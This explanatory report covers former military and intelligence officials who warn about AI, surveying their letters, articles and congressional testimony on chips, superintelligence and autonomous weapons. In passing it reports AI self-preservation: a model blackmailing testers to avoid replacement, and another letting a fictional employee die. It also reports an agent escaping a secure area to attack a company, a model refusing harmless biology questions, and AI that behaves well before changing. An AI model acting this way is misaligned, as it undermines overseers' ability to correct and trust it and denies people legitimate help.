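# Former military and intelligence officials as messengers for AI risk

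## Who are the former officials, and what do they mean by AI risk?

Since 2025, retired generals and admirals, former intelligence chiefs and former defence appointees have taken part in the American debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by signing open letters, testifying to Congress and filing court briefs. Some want limits on AI weapons, some want the United States to stay ahead of China, and some fear that people will lose control of the technology. Advocates for AI safety value their support, partly because they hope it will influence conservatives.

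The term "former official" covers anyone who once held a military, intelligence or national-security post and no longer speaks for the government. These officials fall into three groups, though many careers span more than one.

Probably the best-known retired general or admiral to take a position on advanced AI is Mike Mullen, an admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top post in the US military. According to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI*, Mullen signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, whose signers want a ban on building AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is a different case because he knows the technology from running the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

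Former intelligence officials come from agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Paul Nakasone, an Army general who directed the NSA until 2024, joined the board of the AI company OpenAI in June of that year. He also counts among the flag officers. A former CIA chief predicted autonomous weapons systems within four years, TechSpot reported in *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026).

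Political appointees are civilians whom a president picks for senior posts and who usually leave when the president does. Brad Carson, a former General Counsel of the Army, is now president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI policy. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy, heads another group, the AI Policy Network. In June 2026, both signed a letter to Congress about autonomous weapons, and both appear in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*. Carson and Beall are therefore organisers as well as messengers.

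People who sign letters are a small and self-selected part of the national-security profession. Surveys reach a wider pool, whose beliefs may differ from what the letter-writers say in public. The Institute for Security and Technology published one such survey with *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). According to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...* (DiMolfetta, 2026), its respondents ranged from former Under Secretaries to retired flag officers and included serving officials.

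### What they may say after leaving office

Retired officers keep their rank. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, lets them use their titles socially and in business as long as nobody could mistake the use for official sponsorship, according to *Use of Military Rank by Retired Military Members* (2021). When they sign personal documents with their rank, they must show that they have retired, which is why "(Ret.)" follows so many names. They need an overseas commander's permission to use the title in public appearances abroad. The department's directive on political activity encourages retired members to carry out the obligations of citizenship and asks them to avoid any hint of official endorsement.

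Whether the government may punish a retired officer for speaking is a harder question. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain and Democratic senator, after Kelly appeared in a video telling troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Hegseth also opened a process that could cut Kelly's retired rank and pay, and warned of possible prosecution. The government argued that the narrower speech rights of serving troops should also apply to retired officers, because they draw military pay, can be recalled to duty, and remain subject to military law.

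Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this in February in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). He wrote that no court had ever extended those limits to retirees. The limits exist because units in service depend on obedience, and a retiree's opinions do not threaten obedience in the same way. In his view, Congress also could not reduce the First Amendment's protection of free speech by placing retirees under the military code. He temporarily blocked the punishment.

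The ruling gives considerable reassurance to a retired general who wants to warn about AI, but it does not guarantee protection. Leon relied partly on Kelly's position as a legislator, which most retirees lack. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* that the opinion may persuade other judges but does not bind them. Appeal judges heard the case on 7 May 2026 and responded critically to the government's claim, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). One of them, Judge Pan, said the court would probably not settle what test applies to retirees in general, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

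None of this concerned AI directly, but it matters here because retired officers often write to Congress. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article cites 16 retired four-star generals who wrote in July 2025 to save a radar aircraft from cancellation, and a letter about autonomous weapons is much the same kind of speech. Forty-one retired officers told Leon in an amicus brief (a written argument from people who are not parties to the case) that many veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal. If they are right, the former officials who do speak about AI may be unusually bold or unusually secure.

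Former intelligence officers face a narrower but permanent restriction. Everyone who joins the CIA signs a lifelong secrecy agreement, and former staff must submit writing on intelligence matters to a review board before they share it. The board looks only for classified information, and the CIA states that it will not refuse permission solely because a text embarrasses or criticises the Agency. A former CIA director can therefore call AI dangerous in public but cannot publish any classified evidence behind that opinion, so the audience has to take such evidence on trust.

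A 2018 defence law, which the Department of Defense's *DoDI 1000.32* (2020) puts into practice, also bars recently retired senior officers and their civilian equivalents from lobbying with respect to the Department. The ban lasts two years for officers of three stars and above and one year for lower-ranking senior officers, according to Mondaq's *What All Defense Contractors Should Know About New DOD-Specific Lobbying Restrictions*. The Pentagon has asked Congress to loosen the ban in the 2027 defence bill, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The ban does not restrict someone like Mullen, who left the military in 2011.

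### What a title tells an audience

Editors clearly think that rank attracts readers. When Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, wrote about AI for Fortune, the magazine ran the piece as *A retired general's warning* (2026). Such a headline suggests that the writer spent years in command and has some familiarity with classified information.

High rank is not evidence that an officer understands machine learning. Mullen's time as chairman of the Joint Chiefs ended more than a decade before chatbots became common, and a naval career does not prepare a person to judge how a neural network will behave in training. But a chairman does know how states react to new weapons and how orders go wrong under pressure, and both are part of the problem. An officer's rank should therefore count most on questions about how armed forces will use AI, and least on whether an AI system will develop aims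 of its own, unless the officer has a background like Shanahan's.

Former officials also have no authority to set policy, may not know what current policy is, and quite often oppose it. In March 2026, more than two dozen people, including former defence and intelligence officials, signed a protest to Congress against the Pentagon's move to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts a supplier's role in defence contracts. Gizmodo's headline, *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*, listed the former officers first, although they were opposing the department they had once served.

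### Four kinds of danger

Former officials' warnings about AI fall into four groups, according to what causes the harm.

**Misuse by adversaries** happens when a hostile state or terrorist group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The system itself may work perfectly. In September 2026, the journalist Justin Hendrix opened a Washington panel that included Shanahan by reading out recent headlines. One was about Anthropic's report that Iran had used the company's AI model to target US Navy warships. Another was about a reported attempt by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, to build ballistic missiles with Anthropic's AI. Both are in Hendrix (2026), *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

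**Falling behind China** is the danger of having too little AI, or of depending on someone else's. The theme of Dees's article, for example, is an "AI arms race" that America cannot fight with technology it does not control. People in Washington usually see China as the rival in such a race. Those who worry most about this tend to favour faster development at home, along with export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips and other technology abroad.

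**Military use without adequate human judgement** means that the armed forces rely on an AI system for a decision that a person should have made or checked. In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had misidentified materials on board. The account rests on an anonymous source, who told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", according to Ruberry's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (2026). The signers of the June 2026 letter wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop an AI weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

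**Loss of control through misalignment.** Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. If people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down such a system, they have lost control of it. The standard example is a test that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when it faced retraining or replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (July 2026) cites the test as a sign that existing safeguards may fall short. The setting was artificial and the researchers stayed in charge throughout, so the result is evidence of misaligned behaviour but not of a loss of control.

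The last two kinds are easy to confuse because both can involve a weapon doing something nobody wanted. If a drone strikes the wrong truck because its software misread an image and no one checked, that is a failure of human judgement in military use. A drone that kept evading its operators' attempts to recall it, to pursue an objective they never gave it, would be a case of lost control. Better oversight of targeting would help with the misread image but might do little about a system that resists oversight.

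The phrase "AI is a national-security risk" covers all four, but it can lead people to different and even nearly opposite policies. A senator who hears it after the news about Iran will think of hostile users and may want tighter control over access to American models. An admirer of Dees's article could agree with the phrase, take it to mean an arms race, and conclude that the country should build AI faster. After the incident with the Chinese vessel, it might suggest stricter rules for the Pentagon, and after the blackmail test, it might suggest slowing AI development down.

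Sometimes the speakers themselves leave unclear which risks they mean. In May 2026 Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and a co-author from the other party published a New York Times essay titled *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*. Its first few sentences mention immediate risks to national security, competition with authoritarian powers and the technology's "profound dangers". This breadth helps people from two parties sign the same text, but it also makes it hard to tell from a signature alone which danger a former official has in mind.

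### Why conservatives matter, and two claims to test

Advocates who cannot persuade any conservatives will get very little into federal law. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and any new federal law on AI needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. His administration also controls the Pentagon's own rules. Republicans chaired both Armed Services committees when the letters of 2026 arrived. The March letter about Anthropic, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), is addressed to the two chairmen and their Democratic counterparts.

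Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the June letter on autonomous weapons as echoing Vice President J.D. Vance, who had himself called for greater restrictions. Using former officials as messengers looks like an extension of the same approach. The reasoning is that a conservative who would dismiss a warning from a technology company or a liberal campaigner might take it seriously from a general.

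The first claim to test is that former officials make concerns about AI safety credible to conservatives. This would be a messenger effect, a change in an audience's views that comes from who delivers a message rather than from its content. A good test would show comparable groups of conservatives the same words under different names. A Republican senator backing a bill after reading an admiral's letter would not prove the effect, since the senator may have agreed beforehand or been convinced by the argument itself. There are already reasons to doubt the claim. Carson served in Congress as a Democrat, and Susan Rice, who signed the Superintelligence Statement alongside Mullen, was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Kelly affair also shows how quickly a retired officer can become a partisan figure.

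The second claim, a criticism, is that former officials shift the agenda towards competition with China and away from misalignment. This could happen because people describe a new danger in the terms of their old profession, or because organisers recruit officials who already cared most about China. The test is whether the agenda changed after former officials joined, or whether they ask for different things from other advocates. Counting how often they mention China would not settle the question, because Washington was preoccupied with rivalry with China long before they took up AI.

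Both claims could be true, which would be awkward for people who worry mainly about misalignment. Conservatives would have come to see AI as dangerous, but the danger they had in mind would be a Chinese lead, and they might support building faster.

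## What have their open letters and articles asked for?

### Chips for China

Former officials have written to the government about the sale of AI chips to China more often than about any other AI question. On 28 July 2025, twenty people wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to oppose the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 so that it could keep selling to China under the Biden administration's export limits. The Commerce Department stopped those sales in April 2025. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then announced that the government had promised new licences, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*.

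Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter, and Carson signed it. So did Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, and David Feith, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, was the only flag officer to sign. The letter listed no government post for some signers, such as Kyle Bass of the investment firm Hayman Capital and Julius Krein of the journal American Affairs. But Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* counted "more than 20 former national security officials", which is more than the total number of signers.

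The signers first disputed the claim by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that the H20 was a "heavily deprecated chip". They said it beats the H100, which the government already kept from China, at inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Much of the progress in recent "reasoning" models comes from extra inference. Sacks and the signers could both be right, since a chip can be poor at training models but very good at running them.

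From there they made three arguments, one of them about **supply**. AI chips were scarce, Nvidia's newest line was reportedly sold out until late 2025, and Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. H20s use many of the same components and factories as the chips American companies were waiting for, so the signers argued that every H20 sent to China would reduce the supply for American developers. They also cited research projecting that American data-centre demand would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. They called that share unlikely themselves, and it is as much a reason to doubt the demand forecasts as to expect a shortage.

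On **Chinese military use**, the signers argued that H20 chips sold to civilian buyers would also reach the military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves commercial technology into the armed forces, and an American official had said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The signers expected H20s to support autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions. They based this forecast on how the Chinese system works and did not cite any H20 already in a weapon.

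Their last argument was that the reversal would **weaken export controls** in general. Allies might conclude that Washington did not mean what it said, and China or any of the 24 other countries that needed a licence for such chips might press for more concessions. Experience in government matters most for this argument, because people like Pottinger and Feith had dealt with China and with allies from inside an administration.

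Lutnick had already argued for selling the chips, telling CNBC that America should stay one step ahead of what China can build and sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass and signed the letter, thought this naive. MacKenzie quotes him in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* as saying that American companies had handed over technology for years in the hope of a lasting place in the Chinese market, and that China dropped them once it had its own alternatives. They disagreed about whether American chips would delay China's own chip industry or mainly help its AI developers in the meantime, which nobody could settle in July 2025.

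The administration did not reverse course. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and another chipmaker, AMD, sell to China in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Three House Democrats, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), called the deal a "mafia-style shake-down" and asked the administration to undo it.

In October 2025 Pottinger, Baker, Feith and Carson signed another letter, with Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, asking Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act. The Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. The main reason MacKenzie reports in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* is again the supply argument. Sacks had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the bill since September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it, but negotiators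 left it out of the final defence bill, as Lawfare reported.

Less than six months after the H20 letter, its signers had also lost the argument over a stronger chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 chips to China, with 25% of the sales going to the government. The H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The January 2026 rules require tests in an American laboratory and limit exports to half of what a company sells at home, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

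Their next letter was much more ambitious. On 17 June 2026, 22 people asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to add five measures to the annual defence bill. Montgomery, Feith and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, were among seven who had also signed the H20 letter. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives their requests:

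- Congress should review exports of advanced AI chips in the way it reviews arms sales to foreign governments.
- Chinese entities should lose remote access to advanced American chips through cloud services.
- Chips should carry location checks, and companies should have to report possible smuggling.
- Allies should match American limits on the machines that make chips.
- Sanctions should punish "distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of queries in order to copy its abilities.

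The evidence of military use was firmer by this time, and the signers cited news reports that restricted American chips had been found in Chinese military systems. They presented the whole programme as part of a race that the United States was leading but could lose.

House Foreign Affairs Committee records show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that firms wanted to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The figures became public in November 2026, when it was unclear how many chips had arrived. The approvals took place over six months, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Two of the approved buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are on the Pentagon's list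 of alleged Chinese military companies.

Congress now looks likely to act on export controls. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line out of China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The US government still allows the H200, which is a generation older, into China case by case.

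The record does not establish that the former officials brought this about. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had criticised the H20 sales in two speeches the week before the July 2025 letter. The letters may have given useful support to legislators like him who were already critical of the sales.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025, a few days before the GAIN AI Act letter. In about 30 words, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

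Unlike the H20 letter, the statement has no addressee, names no product and does not ask for a decision that one official could make the same day. It leaves open which government should impose the ban, how anyone would enforce it on a rival country, and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. AI researchers disagree about a great deal, so the ban could be permanent if the consensus requirement is read strictly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, interprets it more mildly. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that could cause human extinction.

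Mullen and Rice are the best-known national-security names on the list, but neither seems to have explained why they signed. Hardin's announcement for the institute quotes more than ten supporters but neither of them. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also mentions both without quoting them. The preamble gives little indication of their reasons, because its concerns range from people losing their economic role to "national security risks" and human extinction. An admiral could sign because he fears an AI system that nobody can control, or because he fears what such a system would do to the military balance. The words "safely and controllably" make loss of control the more natural reading.

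Three less famous signers did give reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, said that a technology which might become smarter and faster than humanity, and as lethal, must stay locked up until its developers know that it "cannot escape human control". Beall said that prudent people listen when AI researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, explained his reasons at length the following year. Hardin and O'Brien name only one retired officer, Mullen, and no former head of an intelligence agency.

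The organisers wanted political breadth. O'Brien described including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative commentators, as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters while Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Mullen, who served presidents of both parties, also fits this aim, though the organisers seem to have relied mainly on the conservative commentators to achieve it.

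No ban followed. The nearest thing to an official response in Washington is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in autumn 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026). A year of very rapid progress in AI explains its creation better than an open letter does.

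### A former British defence secretary makes the argument in full

In June 2026 RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published Browne's article *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The article makes the most developed case about loss of control of any statement here by a former defence official. Browne once thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity, and now puts superintelligence on the same scale.

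Much of the article compares AI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that the chance was extremely small and went ahead. Browne writes that today's leading AI scientists, by contrast, warn that nobody has a method for controlling a system more intelligent than people, and they have not calculated that the risk is negligible. Browne also expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

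Browne's own experience supports part of this. As a former defence secretary who has spent years on disarmament, he knows how close the world has come to nuclear accidents under human command, and has some basis for saying that luck played a part. He says he relies on scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the claim that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. He does not address in the article why other researchers are more optimistic about control.

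Browne wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to ban it worldwide. He thinks this is possible because no government gains from a technology that would take power away from all of them. The signers of the chip letters assume nearly the opposite, that advanced AI will serve whoever has it, so China's gain is America's loss. Which of them is right depends largely on whether people would still control the most advanced systems. It matters a great deal who is ahead if they would, but otherwise being ahead mostly means losing control first.

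Browne is also a leading supporter of a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group that lobbies British politicians. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported the campaign's warning that superintelligence could be "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which supporters endorse, is milder than Browne's article. In it, they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and mention the risk of extinction without describing how it would happen. Earl Howe and Lord Robathan, two other former defence ministers, also support the campaign.

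*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers had backed the campaign by July 2026. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads it, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails. She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, which adds national competitiveness to the aims of a campaign about extinction.

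### Generals against closed AI

Two retired American generals used Fortune magazine to ask for something that many AI safety advocates would resist. One of them, Dees, wrote in April 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dees objected to a private company being able to set such limits at all, and was not much concerned with whether they were sensible. He argued that because the government rents access to AI models that companies train and set the rules for, a few firms have "effective veto power" over how the country uses them.

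Dees added an argument about speed. In a contest where models change every few weeks, a military that has to wait for a vendor's approval will fall behind one that does not. China and its partners can adapt open models such as DeepSeek's however they like. Dees therefore asked Washington to invest in open-source models that the United States and close allies could inspect, change and run for themselves. He suggested several ways to get there, including government-led development, partnerships with research institutions and open-weight models built for defence. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter it.)

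Dees's vocabulary can mislead readers from AI safety. He writes that "control matters" above all, and calls the closed AI industry "fundamentally misaligned with the requirements of national defense". He means the Pentagon's control over its suppliers, and does not discuss AI systems that their operators cannot control. He leaves room for guardrails, and says that elected officials and military leaders should settle questions about targeting and autonomy.

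Dees also does not reconcile his proposal for open models with his concern about misuse. He is alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos model can reportedly find and exploit unknown software flaws, and that criminals could use it if it had no guardrails. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but nobody can recall open weights once they are public. This problem mostly disappears if he wants models that only the government and its allies can use, but those models would not be open in the usual sense.

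James "Spider" Marks, a retired major general and former commander of the Army Intelligence Center, made a similar case in July 2026. In *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026) complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology, including some about mitochondria. He argues that the Pentagon should not depend on one AI supplier, because no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. Marks wants the United States to fast-track open-weight models and opposes regulation that would push the country towards closed ones.

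Marks also argues that wider access to responsibly built models would reduce the risk of misuse, because defenders can use them to find weaknesses and no company can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. Defenders do need capable tools, but safeguards that take skill and time to bypass still stop some people, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards altogether. The same month the article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company. Marks does not mention this episode, which Ahmed describes.

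Both generals, like the signers of the June 2026 letter, want to beat China, but their policies conflict. The June signers want sanctions on Chinese firms that copy American models through mass queries. Marks wants America to publish the weights of its models, which would make that kind of copying unnecessary. Former officials who are concerned about China may therefore ask for either tighter or looser restrictions on AI.

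### Weapons, pacing and presidential power

The June 2026 letter on autonomous weapons came from Carson, Beall and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI. Its request is the narrowest after the H20 letter's. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the signers want a human operator to approve each target and decide to engage it, with enough time and information to use real judgement. They added that nobody should rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, which a rule requiring only that a person press the button would allow.

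Former officials have been less prominent in the campaign to slow AI development. The main letter on the pace of development, in July 2026, came from employees of the AI companies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, described it to Democracy Now! as a call to build some brakes in case they are needed.

One other article does not fit any of the four kinds of danger. Cash (2026) wrote *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* for The Steady State, a network of former national-security officials. The article discusses Trump's habit of calling AI "superior intelligence". Cash worries that a president who presents himself as the sole guardian of such a technology could gain too much power over a democracy. The table below omits this article but includes the March 2026 letter about Anthropic, which is hard to classify. Gizmodo reported that the letter's signers warned, among other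 things, that blacklisting an American company makes the country less competitive.

| Statement | Former officials | Request | Dangers raised, main one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 letter, July 2025 | Pottinger, Baker, Feith, Montgomery and others | Stop selling H20 chips to China | Falling behind China; misuse by adversaries |
| GAIN AI Act letter, October 2025 | Pottinger, Baker, Feith, McGuire, Carson | Make chipmakers serve American buyers first | Falling behind China |
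| Letter about Anthropic, March 2026 | Former defence and intelligence officials | Oppose the supply-chain risk designation | Lost American competitiveness, closest to falling behind China |
| Article by Dees, April 2026 | Dees | Build open models that the government controls | Falling behind China; misuse by criminals |
| FDD Action letter, June 2026 | Montgomery, Feith, Tobin, McGuire and others | Pass five export-control measures | Falling behind China; misuse by adversaries |
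| Article by Marks, July 2026 | Marks | Fast-track open-weight models and avoid rules that favour closed ones | Falling behind China |
| Autonomous weapons letter, June 2026 | Carson, Beall | Require a human decision to use lethal force | Military use without adequate human judgement |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Mullen, Rice, Wolfsthal, Beall, Browne | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Loss of control; national-security risks in general |
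| Browne's article for RUSI, June 2026 | Browne | Ban superintelligence in Britain, then worldwide | Loss of control |
| ControlAI campaign statement | Browne, Howe, Robathan | Regulate the most powerful AI systems by law | Extinction, with no cause given |

Only two of the ten statements, the Superintelligence Statement and Browne's article, are explicitly about loss of control. The British campaign comes close. The H20 letter, the June 2026 letter on export controls and the articles by Dees and Marks do not mention it. Of the four American flag officers named in the table, only Mullen has signed a text about loss of control.

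Even that is modest evidence of what Mullen thinks. Signing a 30-word statement takes a minute and commits nobody to a particular law, and the Future of Life Institute was already advertising more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release. Writing repeatedly to ministers and legislators takes more time and exposes a person to more criticism. Feith signed three letters on chips within eleven months, while the administration of a president he had once served was moving the other way. Browne signed the statement, joined a campaign and published an argument that others can attack. Beall gave a reason for signing and runs an advocacy group. Mullen's signature shows that he was willing to put his name to a call for a ban, but not necessarily that he would defend one before a congressional committee.

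## What have former officials told Congress about AI?

Mark Beall gave a similar warning to a congressional committee four months before Mullen signed the Superintelligence Statement. Testifying at a hearing is more demanding for a former official than signing a letter, because members can ask questions and the answers go into a transcript. Witnesses also have less freedom, since the committee picks the subject.

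### Beall's two races

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". One witness, Mark Beall, had been the first AI policy director at the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office that Shanahan ran, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Mark Beall, Jr*. He therefore knew the subject better than most former officials, though from policy work rather than research. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a deputy assistant secretary of defence under George W. Bush who now heads a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

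Beall told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the United States is in two races (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The first is with China, for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. He thought members already understood this race, because great powers have always competed this way and only the tools are new. The second is towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He said China matters in this race too, but beating it would not be enough.

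On the second race, he said that leading scientists fear a loss of control and that the people building these systems are buying bunkers. He would make much the same points when he signed the Superintelligence Statement. He said there could therefore be a crisis if any nation built superintelligence under today's conditions, and that it would be worse if that nation were hostile. In the written version, Beall (2025) concluded that this race "cannot be won – only survived", and compared it to the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war over Cuba.

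This is mostly an argument from authority. The prepared statements do not explain why control would fail. Beall gave a reason only later, when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked him where the red line was. He replied that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and cannot open one up and reason about how it works. In his view, the danger starts once a system can take charge of building its own successors.

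His examples of harm also don't separate misuse from loss of control. He said that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" could destroy electrical grids, create incurable viruses and empty every bank account. Only the phrase "without guardrails" suggests a loss of control.

Beall drew on his time in government mainly to support his account of the first race. He recalled watching from the Pentagon in 2018 as China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a New Year speech, and noticing a well-known book on machine learning on the shelf behind Xi. He took this as a sign that Beijing was serious about AI. He relied on scientists for his account of the second race, as Browne did a year later.

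### Protect, promote, prepare

One of Beall's three groups of recommendations was about protecting American technology. He said the government should stop China's military from buying, stealing or downloading it. He cited an estimate by two think tanks that about 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, had been smuggled into China in the previous year.

To **promote** it, America should deregulate, build faster, and get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers in days instead of months. It should also spread its AI abroad before allies have to settle for China's.

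To prepare for superintelligence, he proposed a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, provided the two sides could verify each other's compliance. The United States would keep competing with China in everything else.

Beall's spoken statement left out the written version's treaty and its line about survival, and suggested talks only if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. But it added the most practical proposal in either version, a classified government programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for their use as weapons. The spoken statement sounds closer to what a committee on China would want to hear, and it gave members a proposal they could put in a bill.

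Beall's second and third recommendations conflict, because deregulation and acceleration would presumably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. He came closest to addressing this when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about state regulation. Beall said that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so America could keep its lead partly by slowing China down. That works for the first race, but in the second a lead is useful only if the leader uses some of it to make its systems controllable. Beall did not say how much of the lead to use for this, or who would decide.

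Under questioning, he went further on some points and asked Congress to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He also wanted Congress to set a capability threshold beyond which companies could no longer publish a model openly, because Chinese developers can download published weights and improve them with the chips they have. Dees and Marks later asked for nearly the opposite.

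He also supported federal guardrails for AI. He said a lax approach to nuclear energy may have led to an accident, and the country lost much of its nuclear power to the regulation that followed. Moderate rules for AI now, he argued, might prevent an overreaction later. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted this argument, which does not depend on a Pentagon career and which people who dislike regulation can accept.

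### Which race members asked about

Fourteen members asked questions, seven from each party.

| What members raised | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| AI that acts against people or escapes their control, as well as China | Dunn, Moran | Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda |
| Mainly the race with China | Moolenaar, LaHood, Johnson, Hinson, Nunn | Moulton, Torres |
| Mainly other subjects, such as jobs, propaganda and testing | None | André Carson, Brown, Khanna |

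Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's top Democrat, played a clip that he attributed to the film The Matrix and spoke of a "rogue AI army". He announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level, to be aligned with human values. Later he asked Clark about an experiment in which an AI system let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail test and about AI that behaves well for months before it changes. When Clark said Dunn need not worry because companies publish such research, Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

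Moran said that AI would soon do its own research, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of a system that the whole world would then have to deal with.

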